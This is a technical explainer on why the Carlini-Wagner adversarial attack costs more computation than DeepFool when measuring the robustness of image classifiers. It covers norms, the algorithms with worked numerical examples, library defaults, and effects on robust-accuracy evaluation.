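# Why the Carlini-Wagner attack is slower than DeepFool, and what its cost does to robustness evaluation

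## The smallest change that fools a classifier, and the cost of finding it

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack measure how easily small changes to an image mislead a neural network. Each searches for the smallest change that makes the network give a different answer. The larger that change has to be, the more robust the network is. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes far more computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, described an algorithm that typically finishes in fewer than three steps. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each of 20 values of a constant. Evaluating a network means repeating the search over hundreds or thousands of images, so the computation needed for each search limits how many images an evaluation can cover.

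### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a class. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives a point x with 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier returns the class with the highest logit.

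This rule divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest logits tie. To fool the classifier, an attack must move x across this boundary. If the change is too small to alter what a person sees in the image, the result is an adversarial example.

What counts as slight depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the change r:

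- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.
- The L0 norm is the number of coordinates that change at all. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels here, rather than separate colour values.)

The norms can give very different measurements of the same change. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range, produces a change of 0.031 in L-infinity, about 1.74 in L2 and 3,072 in L0. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change of 1 in all three. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and they built a separate attack for each of the three. DeepFool mainly uses L2, so L2 is the natural norm for comparing the two methods.

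Both attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights. The attacker can then run a forward pass, which evaluates the network on an input, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient. The gradient measures how much a tiny change to each input coordinate would raise or lower a chosen score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, supports this assumption, arguing that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret and that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to less informed ones, but not the reverse.

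### The minimal perturbation

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x. The problem is then:

Δ(x) = minimum of ‖r‖ over all r such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x) and every coordinate of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

The r that attains the minimum is the minimal perturbation, and Δ(x) is its size. The condition on the coordinates keeps x + r a valid image; the DeepFool paper's formulation omits it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a whole classifier as the average ratio of Δ(x) to the length of x. Many later papers compare the new label with the true label instead of the original prediction, so Δ(x) is zero for an image the classifier already gets wrong.

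If a classifier's decision boundary were flat, a short formula would give the smallest change that crosses it. A neural network's boundary bends, so many points on it can be closer to the input than their neighbours are without being the closest overall. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that even deciding whether a differently labelled input exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common kind whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They showed that such a network can compute any Boolean formula, so an attack that always worked would also determine whether the formula has a solution. No known algorithm does that in polynomial time for every case.

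Exact search is possible on very small networks, but it is slow even there. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) applied the verification program Reluplex to a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Of the 90 searches in each norm, Reluplex finished 38 in L-infinity and 6 in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), and ran out of time on the rest.

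Practical attacks therefore approximate the smallest change. The first came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They used the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a constant times the squared distance plus a loss that falls as the wrong label becomes more likely, and repeated the minimisation for different values of the constant. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reported that this took so much computation that training networks on adversarial examples was impractical at the time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found the method too slow for large datasets and replaced the penalty with a sequence of linear approximations, while Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and looked for a better loss and optimiser.

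### Why an attack can only overstate the distance

If an attack returns a point with a changed label at distance d(x) from the original, then d(x) is an upper bound on Δ(x), the minimum distance to any such point. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) explicitly uses the distances from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as upper bounds. A lower bound requires a proof that no point closer than the bound has a changed label, which Reluplex supplies for tiny networks.

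An attack that searches badly always makes a classifier look more robust than it is, because it either returns a distance that is too large or finds no adversarial example. The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then fooled the distilled networks on every image they tried, using adversarial examples that the older attacks had missed.

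A weak attack can also distort the comparison between two versions of one network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on images from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single gradient step. They tracked the network's robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The single-step attack exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first round of extra training.

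In the 38 finished L-infinity searches, Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.042 for Carlini-Wagner against 0.038 for the true minimum, and put the average gap at about 12 per cent. That makes the attack's bound fairly tight on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the distance the attack had found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true answer fixed this, but random steps did not help much. Marro and Lombardi got closer by running seven attacks on each image and keeping the best result, which overestimated the true distance by 2.04 to 4.65 per cent on average, again on small networks. For networks of ordinary size, nobody knows the true minimum, so researchers compare attacks with each other and treat the shorter distance as the better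 answer.

As a practical safeguard, Carlini and colleagues advise in their 2019 guidelines doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack does no better. They also point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Slowness therefore offers a defender almost no protection, since an attacker with one image to alter can wait. It is a problem for the evaluator, who has to run the search on a whole test set.

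### From one distance per image to robust accuracy

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel each input. In a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator chooses a distance ε in advance, and the attack searches for any misclassified point within ε of the input, usually by maximizing the classifier's loss. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps and moves the point back to within ε whenever a step goes beyond it.

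The usual summary of either kind of test is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack limited to distance ε. With a minimum-norm attack it comes from simple counting:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of inputs).

If an attack on five images returns distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, where zero marks an image that the classifier already gets wrong, accuracy is 80 per cent without an attack, 60 per cent at ε = 0.3, 40 per cent at 0.5 and zero at 1.1. One run per image is enough to produce the whole curve of accuracy against ε. A poor search can inflate these figures. If the attack had returned 0.6 instead of 0.4 for the third image, robust accuracy at 0.5 would have been reported as 60 per cent. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in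 Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, tightening it typically takes more computation.

A fixed-budget attack yields one point on the curve. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, count this as a clear disadvantage of PGD, which has to start again for every new threshold. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) addresses this with a binary search on ε for each image, which still requires several runs. But a fixed-budget attack can stop on an image as soon as it finds any misclassified point, so it may well take less computation if only one value of ε is needed.

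One value of ε is probably not enough to compare defended models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared such models over a range of values and found that their robustness curves often cross. Under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as ε varied.

Attacks also differ in which wrong labels count as success. For an untargeted attack, such as DeepFool, any label other than the original counts. A targeted attack must produce one particular class, and Carlini and Wagner evaluated theirs only in this form. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Attacking every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10. It would take 999 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Carlini and Wagner sampled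 100 classes instead. Comparisons of running times therefore need to specify which version was timed.

### What one attack costs

A simple model covers most of the difference in running time:

time per input = (outer searches × inner iterations × passes per iteration × time per pass) / inputs processed in parallel.

| Factor | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outer searches | Complete reruns of the optimisation for one input, such as one for each value of a penalty constant | Algorithm and its settings |
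| Inner iterations | Steps within one run | Algorithm and its settings; also the input, if the attack stops early |
| Passes per iteration | Forward and backward passes in one step | Algorithm and code |
| Time per pass | Average time for one pass over a batch of inputs | Network, hardware, code and batch size |
| Inputs processed in parallel | Number of inputs in the batch | Hardware memory and code |

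Suppose an attack runs 10 outer searches of 1,000 iterations, each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, and each pass over a batch of 100 images takes 10 milliseconds. The batch then needs 20,000 passes, which take 200 seconds, or 2 seconds per image. A test set of 10,000 images would take about five and a half hours. Larger batches reduce the time per image only until the processor is fully occupied, when the time per pass starts to rise.

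Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of passes per input, which is the same on any machine. Most comparisons here count only gradient evaluations, each of which is one backward pass for one input. The imaginary attack above uses 10,000. Some researchers count both forward and backward passes as queries and set a query budget, which caps the number an attack may use per input. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that capping iterations would be less fair, because some attacks call the network several times per iteration.

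The number of passes per iteration can depend on the implementation as much as on the algorithm. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of published attacks and counted their queries. On CIFAR-10 in L2, the versions of DeepFool in two software libraries, Foolbox and ART, made similar numbers of forward passes (256 and 269), but Foolbox made 255 backward passes and ART made 1,341. Despite the extra passes, the ART version scored worse on the size of its perturbations. Some implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack also do unnecessary work, computing the gradients of two logits separately when a single backward pass through their difference would be enough.

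The formula leaves out any computation an attack does outside the network. This is usually minor, but some attacks solve a separate optimisation problem at every step. In the same benchmark, Foolbox's version of one such attack, Brendel-Bethge, made 660 passes and took 112 seconds, while Foolbox's DeepFool made 511 passes and took 21 seconds. Brendel-Bethge took more than five times as long with less than a third more passes.

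## How DeepFool works and why it stops early

For a classifier with a flat decision boundary, an exact formula gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. DeepFool treats the network as such a classifier at each step, moves to where the flat boundary would be, and checks the label. It stops as soon as the label changes. This takes very few steps, but the stopping point is often much farther from the original input than the nearest adversarial example is.

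### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. It returns one class when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. Its decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. This boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and w is perpendicular to it.

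A change r takes the input x₀ to the boundary if f(x₀) + w·r = 0, which means w·r = −f(x₀). The product w·r can never be larger in size than ‖w‖ times ‖r‖, so

‖r‖ ≥ |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖.

The two sides are equal only when r is parallel to w. The shortest change is therefore

r* = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖²) w,

which is the orthogonal projection of x₀ onto the hyperplane. With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x₀ at the origin, for example, f(x₀) is −10 and ‖w‖ is 5. The distance is 10/5 = 2, and the change is (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). No search is necessary.

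### Repeating the projection on a network

The score of a neural network is not linear, but near any point xᵢ its gradient ∇f(xᵢ) gives a linear approximation:

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r.

DeepFool applies the projection formula to this approximation, with the gradient in place of w:

rᵢ = −(f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²) ∇f(xᵢ), and then xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

If xᵢ₊₁ still has the original label, the attack computes a new gradient there and projects again. Once the label changes, the loop ends, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

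Each step aims exactly at the boundary, where the two classes tie, so the points can approach it without ever crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the sum of the steps by an overshoot factor of 1 + η, with η = 0.02. This pushes the point across the boundary and adds 2 per cent to the distance.

With a single coordinate, the update is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0, which subtracts f(x)/f′(x) from the current guess. An image has thousands of coordinates and the boundary gives only one equation, so infinitely many points solve the linearised problem. DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point, which makes it a variant of Newton's method called the normal flow method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their algorithm is also a form of gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size of |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

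Newton's method speeds up as it approaches a solution. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after a step of length s the true score differs from the linear prediction by at most βs²/2. Halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses the bound to prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary, provided that the input starts close enough to it and the gradient does not become too small on the way. The proof does not show that this is the nearest boundary point. The paper also reports that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four steps on recent image classifiers, close to the original DeepFool paper's figure of fewer than three.

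### A worked example

Two coordinates are enough to show a complete run. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂² − 1,

with the sign of f as the label. The boundary is the parabola x₁ = 1 − x₂². The attack starts at (0, 0.1) and proceeds as follows:

1. The score is 0 + 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so the original label is negative.
2. The gradient is (1, 2x₂) = (1, 0.2), and its squared length is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04.
3. The step is (0.99 / 1.04) × (1, 0.2) = (0.952, 0.190), with length 0.99 / √1.04 = 0.971.
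4. The new point is (0.952, 0.290), where the score is 0.952 + 0.084 − 1 = 0.036.

The score is now positive, so DeepFool stops after one step. The linear approximation gave a score of exactly zero. The remaining 0.036 is the square of 0.190, the distance moved along x₂, and comes from the squared term that the approximation leaves out. If the function were x₁ − x₂² − 1 instead, the error would have the opposite sign, and the first step and every later one would fall short of the boundary. The overshoot factor is meant for this case.

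To find the true minimum, write a point on the parabola as (1 − t², t). Its squared distance from the start is

D(t) = (1 − t²)² + (t − 0.1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4t³ − 2t − 0.2 = 0. Of the three solutions, t ≈ 0.753 gives the closest point, (0.434, 0.753), which is √(0.434² + 0.653²) ≈ 0.784 from the start. DeepFool's step of 0.971 is 24 per cent longer, and the overshoot factor raises it to 0.990.

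### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes, there is a separate boundary between the original class and each of the others. Write fₖ for the logit of class k and k₀ for the original label. At each step, DeepFool computes two quantities for every other class:

- the gap between the logits, f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − fₖ₀(xᵢ)
- the gradient of that gap, w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇fₖ₀(xᵢ).

The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest estimate and projects onto its linearised boundary:

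rᵢ = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖²) w′ₗ.

DeepFool does not always step towards the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the original class has a logit of 5, class A has 4 and class B has 2. If the gradient of the gap between the original logit and the other class's logit has length 0.5 for A and 6 for B, the estimated distances are 1/0.5 = 2 for A and 3/6 = 0.5 for B. DeepFool steps towards B because its gap, though larger, closes much faster.

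The estimates change after every step, so DeepFool may aim at one class first and another later. It can even end on a label that its last step did not aim at. The original algorithm is untargeted, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later used a targeted version in their own attack.

DeepFool also works in other norms. For L-infinity, it divides the gap by the sum of the absolute values of w′ₖ instead of the Euclidean length of w′ₖ. It then moves every coordinate by the resulting amount, up or down according to the sign of that coordinate of w′ₗ.

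### Few steps, but many gradients per step

The projection formula gives both the direction and the length of each step, so DeepFool has no learning rate to tune. It also has no penalty constant, the weight that the Carlini-Wagner attack must search for. In the cost formula from the previous section, DeepFool therefore needs one outer search and usually no more than three inner iterations.

However, each DeepFool iteration needs many passes. One forward pass produces all the logits, but DeepFool also needs a gradient for each class to compare every boundary, and an ordinary backward pass produces the gradient of only one number. Three steps take about 30 gradient evaluations on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 3,000 on ImageNet, which has 1,000. According to the documentation of ARES, a library of attacks, DeepFool is only suitable for tasks with a small number of classes.

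The usual remedy is to consider only the classes with the highest logits. With ten candidates, three steps on ImageNet take about 30 gradient evaluations again. Foolbox's documentation describes a small number of candidates as "usually sufficient and much faster". The shortcut can miss a class like B in the example above, whose logit is low but rises quickly. The result is still a valid adversarial example, but it may be further from the original image than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted an average of 23 gradient computations for DeepFool on an ImageNet network, which would be impossible if each step had included all 1,000 classes.

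Five common implementations have the following default settings:

| Library | Maximum steps | Candidate classes | Overshoot η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 50 | 10 | 0.02 |
| CleverHans | 50 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 100 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| Torchattacks | 50 | No setting to limit them | 0.02 |
| ARES | 50 | No setting to limit them | 0.02 |

These differences affect both time and distance. On ImageNet, a step that includes every class needs 100 times as many gradients as a step with ten candidates. The tiny overshoot in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox makes its distances about 2 per cent shorter than Foolbox's when the steps are otherwise identical. ARES uses the L-infinity norm by default, so its results cannot be compared with L2 distances unless the user changes the norm.

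Batching can matter more than any of these settings. Kim (2020) explains in *Torchattacks* that he had to split batches into single images in the PyTorch framework because the attack needs a separate gradient for each class, which made it slower. The algorithm does not require this split, and the CleverHans code computes the gradients of all candidate classes for a whole batch together. However, it keeps computing them for every image until the last one changes its label or the run reaches 50 steps, so one difficult image can delay the whole batch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a default batch size of one.

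### The original timings

DeepFool appeared a year before the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its authors compared it with the older L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. They measured the time to attack one image and the average size of the perturbation relative to the image:

| Network and data | DeepFool time | L-BFGS time | DeepFool size | L-BFGS size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 110 ms | over 4 s | 0.20 | 0.25 |
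| Fully connected, MNIST | 50 ms | over 2 s | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network (NIN), CIFAR-10 | 1.1 s | over 50 s | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 220 ms | over 7 s | 0.030 | 0.039 |

All eight running times come from a mid-2015 MacBook Pro without GPU acceleration. L-BFGS took at least 32 to 45 times as long as DeepFool and returned slightly larger perturbations. At the time, there was no sign that DeepFool gave up accuracy for speed.

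Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran DeepFool on two ImageNet networks, but gave no L-BFGS figures for them. On a GTX 750 Ti graphics card, an image took 510 ms on CaffeNet and 800 ms on GoogLeNet, about ten times as long as with the single-step fast gradient sign method. Computing 1,000 gradients at every step would have taken far longer, which suggests that these runs used a short list of candidate classes. The fast gradient sign method needed perturbations 13 times as large as DeepFool's on CaffeNet and 25 times as large on GoogLeNet.

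DeepFool was also fast enough to use in training. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks went through five more rounds of training on images that DeepFool had altered. By DeepFool's own measure, robustness rose by 50 per cent on the MNIST networks and by about 40 per cent on NIN.

### Where the search goes wrong

The original paper acknowledges that DeepFool is greedy, meaning that it takes the step that looks best at the time without planning ahead, and that it is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later examined how far its perturbations are from minimal. They started from two properties that any minimal perturbation must have, ignoring the limits on pixel values. It must end on the boundary, since otherwise a shorter change in the same direction would be enough. It must also meet the boundary at right angles, since otherwise another point on the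 boundary would be closer to the original input.

DeepFool's answer in the worked example has neither property. The line from the starting point to that answer crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.938, so stopping beyond the boundary accounts for 0.033 of the excess distance. The remaining 0.154 comes from the direction of the step, which follows the gradient at the starting point. That gradient is 11 degrees from the x₁ axis, while the shortest path is at 56 degrees.

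Running the same update for longer would barely help. Further steps from (0.952, 0.290) lead to a boundary point about 0.941 from the start. Each update moves the current point towards the nearby boundary, and no term in the formula moves it back towards the original input. DeepFool therefore accepts any solution of f(x) = 0, even if another is closer to the original input.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested for the first property by shrinking DeepFool's perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by a range of factors on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. The fooling rate fell sharply only when the perturbations were down to about 90 per cent of their length, whereas even slight shrinking of minimal perturbations would have restored the original labels. The overshoot factor explains only about 2 percentage points of the excess length, so most of it comes from steps that landed well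 inside the region of another class.

For the second property, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. A minimal perturbation has a cosine of 1. On three CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's averages were:

| Network | Cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 27° |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 82° |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 78° |

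LeNet is a small early network, and WRN-28-10 is a much larger one with 28 layers. On the two larger networks, the perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary where it crosses. In the worked example, the perturbation is 24 per cent too long even with a cosine of 0.95.

A low cosine shows that a shorter perturbation exists nearby, but it does not directly give the size of the error. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would mean a perturbation nearly five times as long as the shortest one. On WRN-28-10, however, DeepFool's perturbations measured 0.19, about twice the 0.09 that the same researchers reached with SuperDeepFool, their corrected version of the attack.

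Curvature probably explains the difference between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average curvature of 74, relative to the length of the gradient, for a network with standard training. At that rate, moving 0.014 in the most curved direction changes the gradient by as much as its own length. A perturbation of 0.1 or 0.2 is many times longer than that, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the boundary's normal.

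Part of the error is easy to remove. A line search tries shorter versions of the finished perturbation until it finds where the label changes, and it needs only forward passes. The researchers added one to DeepFool on four CIFAR-10 networks and compared the results with SuperDeepFool, also with a line search:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
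| WRN-28-10, standard training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained, first | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained, second | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, third | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

How much a line search helps depends heavily on the network. On the standard network, it removed only 30 per cent of the gap between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool, so most of the error there came from the perturbation's direction. On the third of the networks trained on adversarial examples, it removed about 70 per cent.

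Stopping early also makes one of the usual checks on an attack ineffective. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see if the result improves. If DeepFool changes the label after three steps, raising the limit from 50 to 100 makes no difference, because the run has already ended. DeepFool therefore passes the check even when its perturbation is twice as long as necessary.

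Errors of this size can change how networks rank because they differ from one network to another. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a type of layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With DeepFool, the median distance more than doubled when max-pooling was used, from 0.40 to 0.90. Five other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, found much shorter distances on both networks, and the increase was only between 21 and 56 per cent.

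## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works and where its iterations go

Unlike DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps going after the label has changed, because it minimises the distance and a penalty for the wrong label together. A constant sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack has to find it by trial. In its usual configuration, it tries nine values and takes up to 10,000 gradient steps for each, or up to 90,000 gradient evaluations for one image and one target class.

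### The objective

The condition on the label gives an optimiser nothing to work with, because the label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss computed from the logits. Write fₜ for the logit of the target class t, and M for the highest logit among all the other classes. The loss is

ℓ(x′) = max(M(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ),

and the L2 attack minimises

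‖r‖² + c · ℓ(x + r).

When κ = 0, if the original class has a logit of 5, another class has 4 and the target has 3, the loss is 5 − 3 = 2. The loss falls to zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and it stays at zero however much higher the target's logit rises. Only the squared distance then has a gradient, and reducing it moves the point back toward the original image. When the point recrosses the boundary, the loss becomes positive again, and the two terms eventually balance close to the boundary.

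For an untargeted attack the loss is the original class's logit minus the highest of the others.

The parameter κ sets the confidence of the result. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the target logit exceeds every other logit by 20, so the attack moves well past the boundary and returns a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they measured distances and raised it to produce adversarial examples that also fool a second network. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the share of examples that fooled both rose steadily with κ and was close to 100 per cent at about κ = 20.

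### Why the loss uses logits

Szegedy and colleagues had used a penalty too, but theirs depended on the probabilities that come out of the softmax. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible losses on 1,000 MNIST images. Four of them show the pattern, here with randomly chosen target classes:

| Loss | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 4.35 | 100% |
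| Gap between the highest other probability and the target's | 3.22 | 44% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Gap between the logits | 3.47 | 100% |

The averages include only successful attacks, so the 3.22 in the second row probably comes from the easier images.

The logit gap works better because it changes at a fairly steady rate. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along it. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial example,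 where the distance term no longer has any influence. For the third loss in the table, the average chosen c was a million.

### Defensive distillation

The same weakness explains why defensive distillation had looked so strong. The method divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax during training, then sets T back to 1 after training. At T = 100, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

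With logits that large, the softmax gives the chosen class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS therefore stopped where it started, and DeepFool failed for the same reason in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The gradients of the logits were still nonzero, and an attack that used them succeeded on every image.

The long optimisation contributed little to this result. L-BFGS also worked again once Carlini and Wagner used it with the logit loss. DeepFool should not have this problem either if it works on logits, as Foolbox's version does by default, because multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the length of its steps.

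Distillation did raise the average distance for a random target, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call their attack's results only slightly worse on distilled networks, although the CIFAR-10 distance rose by about 80 per cent. But when they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, they found practically no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05), whereas the older attack's success rate had fallen from 91 per cent to 0.5 per cent over the same range.

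### Keeping the pixels valid

Every coordinate of x + r has to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner enforce this by optimising a new variable u, from which they compute the image:

x + r = ½(tanh(u) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of u gives a valid pixel and the optimiser doesn't have to enforce the pixel limits.

They also tried two simpler methods. Clipping the image after every step interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, because it changes the image between steps. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, where a pixel that has gone past its limit has a gradient of zero and the optimiser cannot move it back. With the logit loss, the average distance was 3.47 for the tanh change of variables, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective. The change of variables therefore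 does not explain the attack's short distances.

Optimizing over u instead of the pixel values makes some pixels change more slowly. If a pixel has value y, a small change in u changes it by 2y(1 − y) times as much. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. At exactly 0 or 1, the factor would be zero and u would be infinite, so *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) moves the pixel values very slightly towards grey before converting them to u.

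Adam, the optimiser, partly corrects for this. It keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a coordinate with a consistently small gradient still moves. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam reached equally good solutions, but Adam found them much sooner.

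Adam takes short steps. With the usual learning rate of 0.01, the first step changes u by about 0.01, which moves a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005, whereas a DeepFool step covers the whole estimated distance to the boundary.

After the optimisation, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. The adversarial images are so close to the decision boundary that rounding can restore the correct label. When it does, the attack searches for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time until the label is wrong again. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed.

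### Why c needs a search

If c is close to zero, the objective is almost entirely distance, so the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If c is very large, distance has little effect, and gradient descent takes whichever path reduces the loss fastest. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST and found that the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations grew larger.

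A linear classifier shows where the threshold comes from. Take the earlier example with weights w = (3, 4), b = −10 and the input at the origin. Until the point reaches the boundary, the objective is

‖r‖² + c(10 − w·r),

and setting its gradient to zero gives r = (c/2)w. This point reaches the boundary when w·r = 10, which means (c/2) × 25 = 10, or c = 0.8. Any smaller value stops short. Any larger value gives the exact answer, (1.2, 1.6), because past the boundary the loss is zero and extra distance only adds to the objective.

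For a linear classifier, the threshold is 2|f(x₀)| / ‖w‖². DeepFool's projection formula multiplies w by half this number, so a single division gives DeepFool the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for by trial and error.

For a network with a smooth boundary, c has to be at least 2Δ(x) / ‖∇f‖, with the gradient taken at the closest boundary point. This minimum cannot be calculated in advance, because it depends on the point the attack is searching for. It also differs from image to image and depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the labels and boundaries unchanged but divides the required c by 100, so no default value of c can suit every network.

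### A worked search

The search for c is easiest to follow on the two-coordinate example from the previous section, where f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂² − 1 and the attack starts at (0, 0.1) with a negative score. Leaving out the change of variables, the objective is

x₁² + (x₂ − 0.1)² + c · max(1 − x₁ − x₂², 0).

Below the boundary, and for c less than 1, its gradient is zero at

x₁ = c/2 and x₂ = 0.1/(1 − c).

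The score at that point is c/2 + 0.01/(1 − c)² − 1, which reaches zero at c ≈ 0.867. The attack succeeds only if c is above this value.

Carlini's code keeps two bounds, the largest c that has failed and the smallest that has worked. Until the first success, it multiplies c by 10 after every failure. After that, it always tries the midpoint between the bounds. A run counts as a success if the label was right for the attacker at any step, even if it later changed back. Starting from c = 0.01, perfect minimisation would give these nine runs:

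| Run | c | Position of the minimum | Score there | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | (0.005, 0.101) | −0.985 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | (0.050, 0.111) | −0.938 | No |
| 3 | 1 | (0.434, 0.753) | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | (0.275, 0.222) | −0.676 | No |
| 5 | 0.775 | (0.388, 0.444) | −0.415 | No |
| 6 | 0.8875 | (0.434, 0.753) | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.831 | (0.416, 0.593) | −0.233 | No |
| 8 | 0.859 | (0.430, 0.711) | −0.065 | No |
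| 9 | 0.873 | (0.434, 0.753) | 0 | Yes |

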